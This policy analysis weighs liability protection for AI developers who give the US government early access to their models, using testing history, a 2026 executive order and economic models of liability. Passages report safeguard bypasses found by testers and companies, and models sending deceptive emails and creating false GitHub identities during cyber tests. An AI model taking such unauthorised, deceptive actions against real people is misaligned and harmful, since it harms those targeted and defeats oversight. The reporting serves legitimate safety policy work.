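OpenAI had been working with the American testing centre for about seven months when Lehane asked for liability protection in March 2025. It didn't get the protection but kept sharing its models. Anthropic has also shared models since 2024, and in 2026 it opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded it from lawsuits. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, again with no known protection. At least some developers, then, will take part without legal protection. But protection might still bring in companies that stay away, or persuade those already taking part to show the government more.

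### Who has shared models, and how early

At the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers, including Meta, backed a plan for governments to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let UK AISI test an unreleased model. The American and British institutes ran their first joint tests, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, at the end of 2024, and both tested further OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2025. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given UK AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public.

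OpenAI and Anthropic had a chance to leave when CAISI renegotiated their agreements, but in May 2026 a spokesperson described both partnerships as ongoing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

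The public record rarely shows how many days the testers had to test a model. A developer that hands over a finished model two days before launch counts as a participant, just like one that allows a month for testing.

Meta is the most prominent American company missing from CAISI's announced agreements. It may have a private arrangement, and it sent people to a White House meeting on 4 August 2026 about testing. The companies at that meeting agreed to the government's proposed framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige Meta to submit any particular model.

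Developers of open-weight models, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are mostly outside these arrangements. CAISI can test their models without permission once anyone can download them, and it has published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). But such a test comes too late to stop the release, so access before release would be especially valuable for open models.

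### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump gave voluntary testing a more formal basis on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. By the same deadline, officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

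The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. Partners may get a model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could take part by offering only three days. Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, that draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review.

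In return, developers get rules on how officials must handle the model, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of a leak by an insider. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. It does not protect developers from lawsuits. A closing clause says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose model leaked could not sue the government based on the order alone.

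The order could even give claimants new evidence. If the NSA tells a developer that its model is a covered frontier model, the developer has official notice that the model is unusually capable of cyberattacks, and the ten hospitals would want to present that notice to a jury. But the benchmark is classified, so the hospitals might never see the details, and a developer with a good result might be unable to use it in its defence.

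The threshold concerns only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a toxic gas but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's own agreements would still allow it to test for chemical and biological risks. The order does not name CAISI, and it lists the head of NIST only among the officials whom others must consult. A statute that rewarded developers for letting the government test their models would have to specify whether an NSA review counted.

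The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, because they don't depend on developers for money. Outside assessment would matter more if a designation affected lawsuits, but at present a developer mainly loses time when a designation is mistaken.

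### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the White House finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The final version was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about it mainly from people whom officials or companies briefed.

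Axios' *Scoop* relays the fullest account of the framework. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several offices review the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. At the 4 August meeting, companies were told to submit models as close as possible to their public form.

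Testing a near-final model reveals more about the product that people will use, but it leaves less time to retrain the model if testers find something serious.

Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, though the reports are not entirely clear. If she is right, the companies agreed to a considerable sacrifice, because developers use their newest models to write code and do research, and a month of restricted use could slow work on the next model. They agreed to this in a meeting, without protection from lawsuits, but complying would be harder when a rival is about to launch.

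The framework leaves out open models. Some people in the industry think this will help companies that are trying to catch up, because they will face one fewer obstacle. Others told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If they are right, testing already has commercial value without legislation.

### What developers received instead

The most direct benefit is specialist testing that draws on the government's classified knowledge. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Under Executive Order 14409, officials can also share their classified cyber assessments with developers, but only "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of receiving them.

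The prospect of government business is a weaker explanation for voluntary testing than it seems. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Only two of the four had announced testing agreements with CAISI at the time, so an agreement was evidently not a condition. Cooperating on testing also doesn't protect a company from losing the government's favour over something else, as happened to Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in 2026 after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

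Reputation probably matters more. A developer can tell customers and investors that government specialists examined its model, and it benefits whether or not the tests were thorough. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

Developers may also take part to show that voluntary testing works and so avoid stricter requirements. A day before CAISI announced the May 2026 agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering clearance of models before release. The possibility of stricter requirements remained after the June order. On 10 November, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and a New York Republican introduced his bill for compulsory NSA reviews. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers can't replace the government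 because they lack the necessary security clearances.

No one can say how much each of these inducements contributed, because they arrived together and the companies haven't explained their reasoning in detail.

### How voluntary was it in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

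Officials feared that attackers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock that ability, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new models, Fortune (2026) reported.

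The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced that it would expand its work with the government.

GovCon Wire lists four commitments. The first is to give officials access to new models before release for evaluation. Anthropic had been sharing models since 2024, so the controls can't explain why it started doing so, but they probably explain why it promised more at that moment.

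On 25 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

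Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No known law obliged OpenAI to wait, but it had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market and could reasonably fear the same treatment if it refused. The wider release followed on 9 July, after the Commerce Department had approved it, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which relayed an Axios report. Because OpenAI waited for approval, it was not acting quite freely, whatever the order says about licences.

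ARI goes further and claims, without citing a source, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record contains two clear episodes, both in June 2026, and in Anthropic's case the government acted against models that were already released. "Regularly" is too strong unless there are undisclosed cases. The complaint about criteria is much better supported, since the cyber threshold is classified and the August framework is secret. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, reached a similar view from the opposite political direction and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

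This kind of pressure can outweigh the legal risk of testing. In the earlier example, a bad CAISI report added $100 million to the developer's expected damages if the hospitals sued. If any one model has a 1% chance of leading to such a lawsuit, the report adds $1 million to the expected cost of releasing it. If the model would earn $10 million a day, a 13-day delay like OpenAI's postpones $130 million of revenue, some of which may go to rivals for good. These figures are invented, but the estimated legal cost would have to be far too low for lawsuits to matter more than permission to sell.

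The same pressure could make developers less candid. Reuters, citing The Information, said in October that the three senior officials due to move from the testing centre to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who head the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A developer that shows the centre a dangerous ability may soon be showing it to people who can delay the launch, and protection from lawsuits would not prevent such a delay.

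### Did the tests change anything?

The best evidence of what voluntary testing has achieved comes from ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in it, which an attacker could have used to take control of a customer's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, and CAISI published its own account of the work. CAISI had early access to the product, but it found these weaknesses in the version already on sale. The case therefore supports giving governments continued access after release at least as much as it supports testing before release.

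OpenAI also said that UK AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. Anthropic said that testers from both institutes had found several ways past the filters meant to stop Claude from answering dangerous requests. One finding led Anthropic to restructure part of its safeguards instead of just blocking the method the testers had used.

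Companies choose which cases to publish, and a developer has little reason to publicise a fault it didn't fix, so the published cases can't show how often testing leads to a repair. They also don't show that the developer's own staff would have missed the faults. But the reports are specific, and CAISI's account of the most serious fault supports OpenAI's, so they are good evidence that government testers can find real problems and that developers will sometimes fix them quickly without any legal reward.

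The evidence from 2026 is less clear. According to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards with help from government agencies and Amazon, and says the new version blocks the workaround in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government's intervention led to that change, but private companies had found the fault. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's director joined technical meetings with Anthropic only after other officials had become involved.

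The government changed the timing of GPT-5.6's release. Nobody has reported what the extra testing found or whether OpenAI altered the model because of it. A delay with no known fixes could mean that the model was already safe enough or that the testers ran out of time.

Outsiders will find it harder to learn about later cases, because most news of a fault now has to come from the developer or a leak. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal. The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, according to the AP.

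Testing has also caused trouble. UK AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July. Nolan reports that the actions included sending deceptive emails and creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. If someone had suffered a serious loss, it would have been unclear whether to sue the institute, the developer or both. A developer might reasonably want protection from such claims, which is a much narrower request than immunity for everything customers later do with the model.

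### How companies kept earlier promises

Developers have made other voluntary promises since 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing by outsiders, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed guide they had written.

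The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. The scores probably understate what companies do in secret, because a company with excellent security may not want to describe it to potential thieves. They may overstate what companies do in other areas, since a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. The study is better evidence of how unevenly companies account for their promises than of how safely they behave.

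Companies made a promise in Seoul in May 2024 that was easier to check. They agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025, and 20 companies eventually signed. The promise required little more than publishing a document, but at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 signatories with such a policy.

These results can support either legal protection or a legal duty backed by fines. If companies keep voluntary promises only about half the time, a legislature might achieve more with a statute that withdraws valuable protection whenever a developer breaks its word. A duty backed by fines would also reach companies that don't want the protection.

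### Whom legal protection might still attract

No frontier developer has had liability protection for sharing models with a government, so nobody can compare companies with and without it. Even if some had it, there would be too few developers for a convincing comparison. If Congress passed a protection in 2027 and Meta signed an agreement a month later, Meta might have done so because of the law, a new model, or a call from the White House.

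No known verdict against a developer has relied on a government test. Companies may be sharing freely because their lawyers consider that risk remote, and the first large award based on a CAISI report could change their minds. The record since 2024 comes from a period when lawsuits were rare, so it is a less reliable guide to how developers would behave if lawsuits became common.

Public announcements also don't show how much the participants share. A developer can give access only a few days before launch, withhold its internal test results or send a single engineer to answer questions. Legal protection might improve cooperation without attracting new participants, but only if the statute required fuller access. SB 3444 would have given a developer that did the minimum the same protection as one that did more.

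Of the companies not taking part, Meta and other American developers that publish open weights may have the most to gain from legal protection. They can't withdraw a model once they've published it, so a warning from CAISI just after release would be evidence of a danger they could do little about. Protection might persuade them to allow testing earlier. But the August framework excludes open models, so officials would first have to invite them to join.

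Smaller developers may worry more than large ones about a single lawsuit, because it could bankrupt them, and they have fewer lawyers to negotiate an agreement. The government would also gain less from their participation, because many have less advanced systems that the framework would probably exclude anyway, and CAISI has little capacity to test them.

Chinese developers are the least likely to respond to an offer of liability protection. Those with few assets in the United States would gain little from it, because American tort claims against them are hard to enforce. The Chinese government might also object to developers showing unreleased models to American officials.

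Liability protection would reward participating companies mostly for what they already do. The government would get something new from them only if the law also required earlier or fuller access, or repairs they would not otherwise make.

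## How legal protection changes a developer's reasons to take care

Protecting a developer from lawsuits changes who pays after a disaster and how much the developer gains by preventing one. Economists usually study this with a simple model in which a company spends on safety until another dollar would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar.

### The standard model

The most relevant model comes from Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though by less with each extra dollar. An accident causes harm h, the company can pay at most y, and the victims sue with probability q. For AI, it makes sense to define q as the probability that they sue and win, since misuse claims are so hard to prove.

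Society does best when the company chooses x to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

The company minimises its own costs instead:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, because a company can't pay more than it has. If victims always win and the company can always pay in full, the two expressions are identical, and the company chooses the right amount of care without a regulator. If either condition fails, the company spends too little on care.

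Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth 0.015 × $10 billion, or $150 million, to society. The developer could pay at most $4 billion and would be held liable half the time, so the safeguard saves it only 0.015 × 0.5 × $4 billion, or $30 million. It would therefore buy the safeguard at $20 million but not at $40 million, even though society would still come out $110 million ahead at the higher price.

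Now suppose a statute gives the developer immunity for letting CAISI test the model, whatever the result, much as SB 3444's federal route would have done. The developer expects to pay no damages with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard saves it nothing. It keeps the $20 million, and society loses $150 million of expected benefit.

A stricter statute would withdraw the immunity if the test detected that the safeguard was missing. Assume the developer releases the model anyway. Without the safeguard it faces an expected liability of 0.02 × 0.5 × $4 billion, or $40 million, but only if the testers notice. With the safeguard it is immune. If d is the chance of detection, the safeguard is worth

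$40 million × d

to the developer, which buys it only if d is above one half. A very good test would actually give it more reason to take care than ordinary liability does. At d = 0.9 the safeguard is worth $36 million, because installing it also removes the $10 million of expected liability that would otherwise remain. Even perfect detection gets the figure only to $40 million, still far below $150 million.

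The result is worse if the developer may fix a fault after the test and keep its immunity. If it waits, it pays $20 million for the safeguard only when the testers find the fault. If they find it with probability d, waiting costs $20 million × d on average, which is less than $20 million unless detection is certain, so the developer waits. If d is 0.6, the model reaches the public without the safeguard 40% of the time. Late repairs tend to cost more, though. If a repair after the test cost $35 million because it delayed the launch, waiting would cost $21 million on average at the same d, and the developer would install the safeguard before the test.

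### When rules and lawsuits work better together

Shavell built his model to compare lawsuits with safety regulation. A regulator who can't see each company's particular risk has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. A company that fears lawsuits adjusts its care to the risk it knows it creates, but it takes too little care if it might escape suit or go bankrupt. Using both is therefore often best, with the standard set lower than it would be under regulation alone.

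In his numerical example, accidents at different companies would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If there were no lawsuits, the best standard would require every company to spend $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard is only $70, and all but the least dangerous companies choose to spend more than that. If each has $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, lawsuits are too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so the best standard is $86.12, as it would be without lawsuits.

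Immunity in return for access would remove the lawsuits without putting a standard in their place. Shavell's regulator can stop a company from operating until it meets the standard, but CAISI can't. Lawsuits may do little in the safeguard example, where the developer would lose only half of them and could pay only 40% of the harm, but that isn't enough reason to replace them with tests, as a supporter of immunity might propose.

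Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the danger that companies don't, as an agency with classified information about weapons might. If the danger is greater than developers think, they will take too little care even when they are fully liable. A government test can correct their estimate, but this gives a developer a financial reason to spend more on safety only if the developer would bear some of the loss. Immunity would therefore lose some of the benefit of the government's knowledge.

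In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; journal version 1990), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen also favoured using both methods, but for a different reason. The companies in their model can always pay damages, but don't know how much care a court will demand. Spending more on safety makes an accident less likely, and also makes a court less likely to blame the company if one happens. Suppose the $20 million safeguard lowers the developer's chance of losing in court from 50% to 20%. Its expected liability falls from $40 million to 0.005 × 0.2 × $4 billion, or $4 million. The safeguard is then worth $36 million, instead of the $30 million it would be worth if the chance of losing stayed at 50%.

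A company that is only slightly unsure of the legal standard will tend to spend too much on care to stay on the safe side. One that is very unsure may spend too little, because a bit more care hardly changes its chances in court. A minimum safety standard reduces underspending but makes overspending worse. Kolstad and colleagues found that where such a standard helps, it should normally be lower than the ideal level of care, because the fear of lawsuits leads companies to take more care than it requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. AI developers are probably closer to the very unsure company, because courts have decided so little about AI.

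Both models assume that a company that meets the standard can still be sued, which was also the general legal rule when Shavell wrote. Immunity for passing a test would remove the liability that makes dangerous companies do more than the minimum.

### Developers that could not pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this happens to firms as well as individuals. In the safeguard example, the developer needs at least $2.67 billion in assets before the threat of liability gives it enough reason to buy the safeguard. A developer with $1 billion would save only $7.5 million in expected damages, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard with or without immunity.

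A developer has little reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. If an emergency shut-off would reduce the damage from $10 billion to $5 billion, a developer with $4 billion would still lose everything, so the shut-off would save it nothing.

A small effect works in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, victims cannot collect money it has already spent on safety, so care is slightly cheaper for a company with few assets. This hardly matters for rare disasters. In the example, it makes the safeguard about $50,000 cheaper.

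Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much but many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown several times over since mid-2025, when his figures were current. The largest developers can therefore probably pay for all but the very worst disasters, and immunity would remove an incentive that now works reasonably well on them.

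Trout himself came to doubt that limited assets are the industry's main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race of historic importance. This is a serious objection to the whole model. But if developers care so little about liability, an offer of immunity won't persuade many of them to accept tests either.

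### Uncertain courts and the recklessness exclusion

The developer in the example buys the safeguard only if it thinks it would lose more than a third of the lawsuits. If it expected to lose one in five, it would value the safeguard at $12 million and leave it out, even if that expectation was mistaken. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) warned that developers may escape liability for criminals' misuse of their models, or may "believe and act as if they will".

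Arnold proposed strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For harm from stolen or openly published model weights, he suggested that Congress could combine strict liability with a safe harbour that developers would apply for. A conditional safe harbour would give developers a stronger reason to take care if liability were made stricter first. If victims won 90% of cases, losing immunity would cost the developer $72 million instead of $40 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard if the chance of detection was above about 28%.

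Most proposals would leave developers liable for recklessness. Suppose victims can recover only by proving that the developer knowingly left out the safeguard, so installing it prevents such a claim. The safeguard is then worth $80 million (0.02 × $4 billion) to the developer, multiplied by the victims' chance of proving recklessness. The developer buys it if that chance is above 25%.

That figure is possible, particularly if CAISI has warned the developer in writing. But the exclusion also rewards a developer for not knowing about a danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. Ordinary liability already encourages some of this, but a recklessness exclusion would encourage more because the case would depend entirely on what the developer knew. The exclusion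 works best if the developer can't avoid being warned, for example because CAISI chooses what to test and keeps a record that victims can later obtain.

### Reputation

A developer that is immune from liability can still lose customers after a disaster. If it expected to lose more than about $1.33 billion of business, it would buy the safeguard for that reason alone. The largest developers could easily lose that much.

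Concern for reputation gives developers more reason to prevent some harms than others. Customers tend to leave a company whose product hurts them, but the people hurt in an attack involving a model are often not the developer's customers. Trout expects competition to make developers fix frequent errors, such as false answers, but to do much less about rare catastrophes. One developer's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, and because rivals would share that loss, no single company has enough reason to prevent it.

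*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a partly similar result in a model of one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents and generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider gains from safety only through the fees the businesses pay, and may invest too little. The analysis is much the same if the provider is liable. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so its results have little bearing on the $10 billion disaster, but they suggest that developers may skimp even on everyday safety.

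Immunity could also weaken the reputational pressure on developers to take care. Customers punish a developer when they learn it was at fault, often from documents that would stay private if a judge dismissed the case early.

### Insurance

Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else bears the loss. If an insurer can't tell whether a developer has the safeguard, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by buying the safeguard. If the insurer can tell, it can charge more to developers without it. For $10 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected claims would be $100 million without the safeguard and $25 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $75 million in premiums, more than twice what it saves under liability alone.

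The developer would not buy that policy voluntarily, because it would pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $40 million, so the law would have to require it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. The law could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this may shut out small companies that do valuable work.

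Government tests could help insurers see which developers are careful. But if developers were immune from liability, insurers would have no claims to pay and so no reason to check. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. Trout notes, however, that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, nuclear harm and warlike acts, which together account for much of what governments test for. He would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own together.

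### Dangers that no test looks for

So far the testers have had some chance of noticing the missing safeguard. If they never look for the danger, the chance of detection, d, is zero, and an immunity that depends on detection has the same effect as one that depends only on access. A developer immune from all misuse claims would then have a financial reason to move staff from untested dangers to tested ones. If a test covered only cyberattacks, for example, work on preventing chemical weapons misuse would lose staff.

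A statute could avoid this by protecting a developer only against claims about dangers that CAISI tested for. The developer would remain liable for the rest, so a safeguard against an untested danger would still be worth $30 million to it. The parties would argue about which danger had caused the harm, but that is a smaller problem than removing the incentive altogether.

### Who would opt in first

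Developers that already let CAISI test their models would probably join first, since it would cost them almost nothing extra.

For other developers, joining might cost, say, $15 million in staff time and delay. A developer with the safeguard expects to pay 0.005 × 0.5 × $4 billion, or $10 million, in damages, so immunity isn't worth $15 million to it. One without the safeguard expects to pay $40 million, so it joins. Immunity in exchange for access therefore appeals most to the developer most likely to cause a disaster.

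Whether a careless developer joins the scheme also depends on its assets. A careless start-up with $400 million stays out because its expected liability is only $4 million, since bankruptcy would limit what it paid. The scheme attracts careless developers with enough money to fear a lawsuit, which are also the ones that liability could most easily have made more careful.

If the developer loses immunity when the testers detect the missing safeguard, the careless developer's gain falls to $40 million × (1 − d), where d is the probability of detection. A careful developer that is sure to pass still gains $10 million. The careful developer gains more only if d is above three quarters, a higher threshold than the one half needed to make a developer buy the safeguard.

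### Which designs keep the incentive

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) takes a more favourable view of legal protection. It argues that limiting liability can lead companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, and cites the American law on nuclear accidents. The model supports this argument if the limit applies only when someone has verified the developer's care. The table compares several rules for the same developer and $20 million safeguard.

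| Rule | What the safeguard is worth to the developer | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $30 million | Yes |
| Protection only for information given to CAISI | About $30 million | Yes |
| Immunity for access | Nothing | No |
| $2 billion cap for access | $15 million | No |
| Presumption for access that cuts the chance of losing to 30% | $18 million | No |
| Immunity, lost if the test detects the missing safeguard | $40 million × d | If d is above 1/2 |
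| $2 billion cap, lost if the test detects the missing safeguard | $15 million + $20 million × d | If d is above 1/4 |
| Immunity only for incidents below $500 million | $30 million | Yes |

A cap on liability can work with less reliable tests than immunity can, because a developer whose unsafe model passes the tests is still liable for damages up to the cap. Lawmakers who doubt the tests should therefore offer less protection.

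The last rule is one of Ball's weaker versions, with no protection above the threshold. Under it, developers keep their incentive to prevent the $10 billion disaster but lose it for smaller incidents, where liability works best because developers can usually pay for the harm in full. SB 3444 would have done roughly the reverse. That might do less damage than it seems to if one safeguard prevents both kinds of harm. If the safeguard also prevented an expected $100 million a year of smaller losses, the developer would save $50 million a year by buying it, and so would buy it even with immunity for disasters.

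Giving developers immunity in exchange for access to their models could still be worthwhile, even if it made them less careful, if the tests revealed dangers they would have missed. In the example, the exchange costs society $130 million, which is the safeguard's $150 million benefit minus its $20 million price. The tests would have to prevent at least $130 million in expected harm beyond what voluntary testing would have prevented.

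The $10 billion and the two probabilities are invented, but whatever their values, if developers get immunity just for giving access, safeguards do nothing to reduce their liability for the claims that immunity covers. The other results depend mainly on d, which evaluators could estimate by secretly removing known safeguards from some test copies and counting how often the testers noticed. Where developers buy liability insurance, the premiums would give a rough idea of what they expect to pay in damages.

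It would be hard to find out whether protection had made developers less careful, because their safety budgets depend on many other things. A statute could require protected developers to report what they spend on each kind of danger. If a company cut its spending on the dangers the protection covered but not on the others, that would be fairly good evidence of moral hazard.

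## What similar bargains did in other industries

American law has tied legal protection to safety in other industries, in some cases for decades. Medical devices are the most useful comparison. Manufacturers go through either a long federal review or a short one, and only the long one protects them from most lawsuits.

### Long and short reviews of medical devices

In the early 1970s about 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. Companies did not need federal approval to sell a new device, and some states began to set their own rules. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the job of reviewing risky devices and barred states from imposing any safety "requirement" that differed from or added to the federal ones.

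A new high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, can reach the market in two ways. For premarket approval, the manufacturer submits its full design, the proposed label and every study it knows of. The FDA approves the device only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the manufacturer then needs permission for any change that would affect safety. In the quicker process, called 510(k) after a section of the original act, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one that never needed approval.

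The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) review, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Both figures came from a 1987 congressional hearing. Most devices went through the shorter 510(k) review. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices under 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

Medtronic told the FDA in October 1982 that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The agency cleared the lead at the end of November but warned that clearance was not an endorsement of its safety. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, probably because of a defect in the lead, and she needed emergency surgery. The U.S. Supreme Court let her sue for negligence, since the FDA had only compared the lead with older products.

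In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 barred Charles Riegel's claims about the design and labelling of a Medtronic catheter. The catheter had burst in his artery in 1996, two years after the FDA gave it premarket approval. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label, in a kind of artery the label warned against. The 1976 law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for a device. The FDA had judged the catheter safe enough to sell and required Medtronic to keep making it the same way, so a verdict that Medtronic should have made it differently would have been an additional state requirement.

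Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, argued that juries are bad at setting safety standards because they see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. The same could happen in the hospital case, where the jury would not hear from hospitals whose software the model had helped repair. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a problem. She also pointed out that Congress had provided no other compensation for people hurt by approved devices. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but found no sign that Congress in 1976 had thought lawsuits were holding back new devices. Manufacturers were protected in large part because Congress chose the word "requirement".

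The decision left one kind of claim open. A state can still award damages when a manufacturer breaks the FDA's rules, because the state is then enforcing the federal requirement rather than adding to it. A similar rule for AI would let the hospitals sue a developer that had released a different model from the one the government approved.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Court relied on the FDA's decision that the device was safe enough to sell and on the manufacturer's duty to keep to the approved design, not on the number of hours the review took. CAISI makes no such decision, and developers change their models almost weekly. A CAISI test could still take as many hours as a premarket approval. Eight evaluators working eight-hour days for 20 working days would spend 1,280 hours on a model, slightly more than the FDA's average for a device.

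In one respect a CAISI test has less legal weight than a 510(k) review, because a company that needs 510(k) clearance can't sell the device without it. Device makers therefore go through federal review whether or not it protects them from lawsuits. Their experience can show how protection affects a company's behaviour, but not whether companies would volunteer for testing to get it.

### What device makers did after 2008

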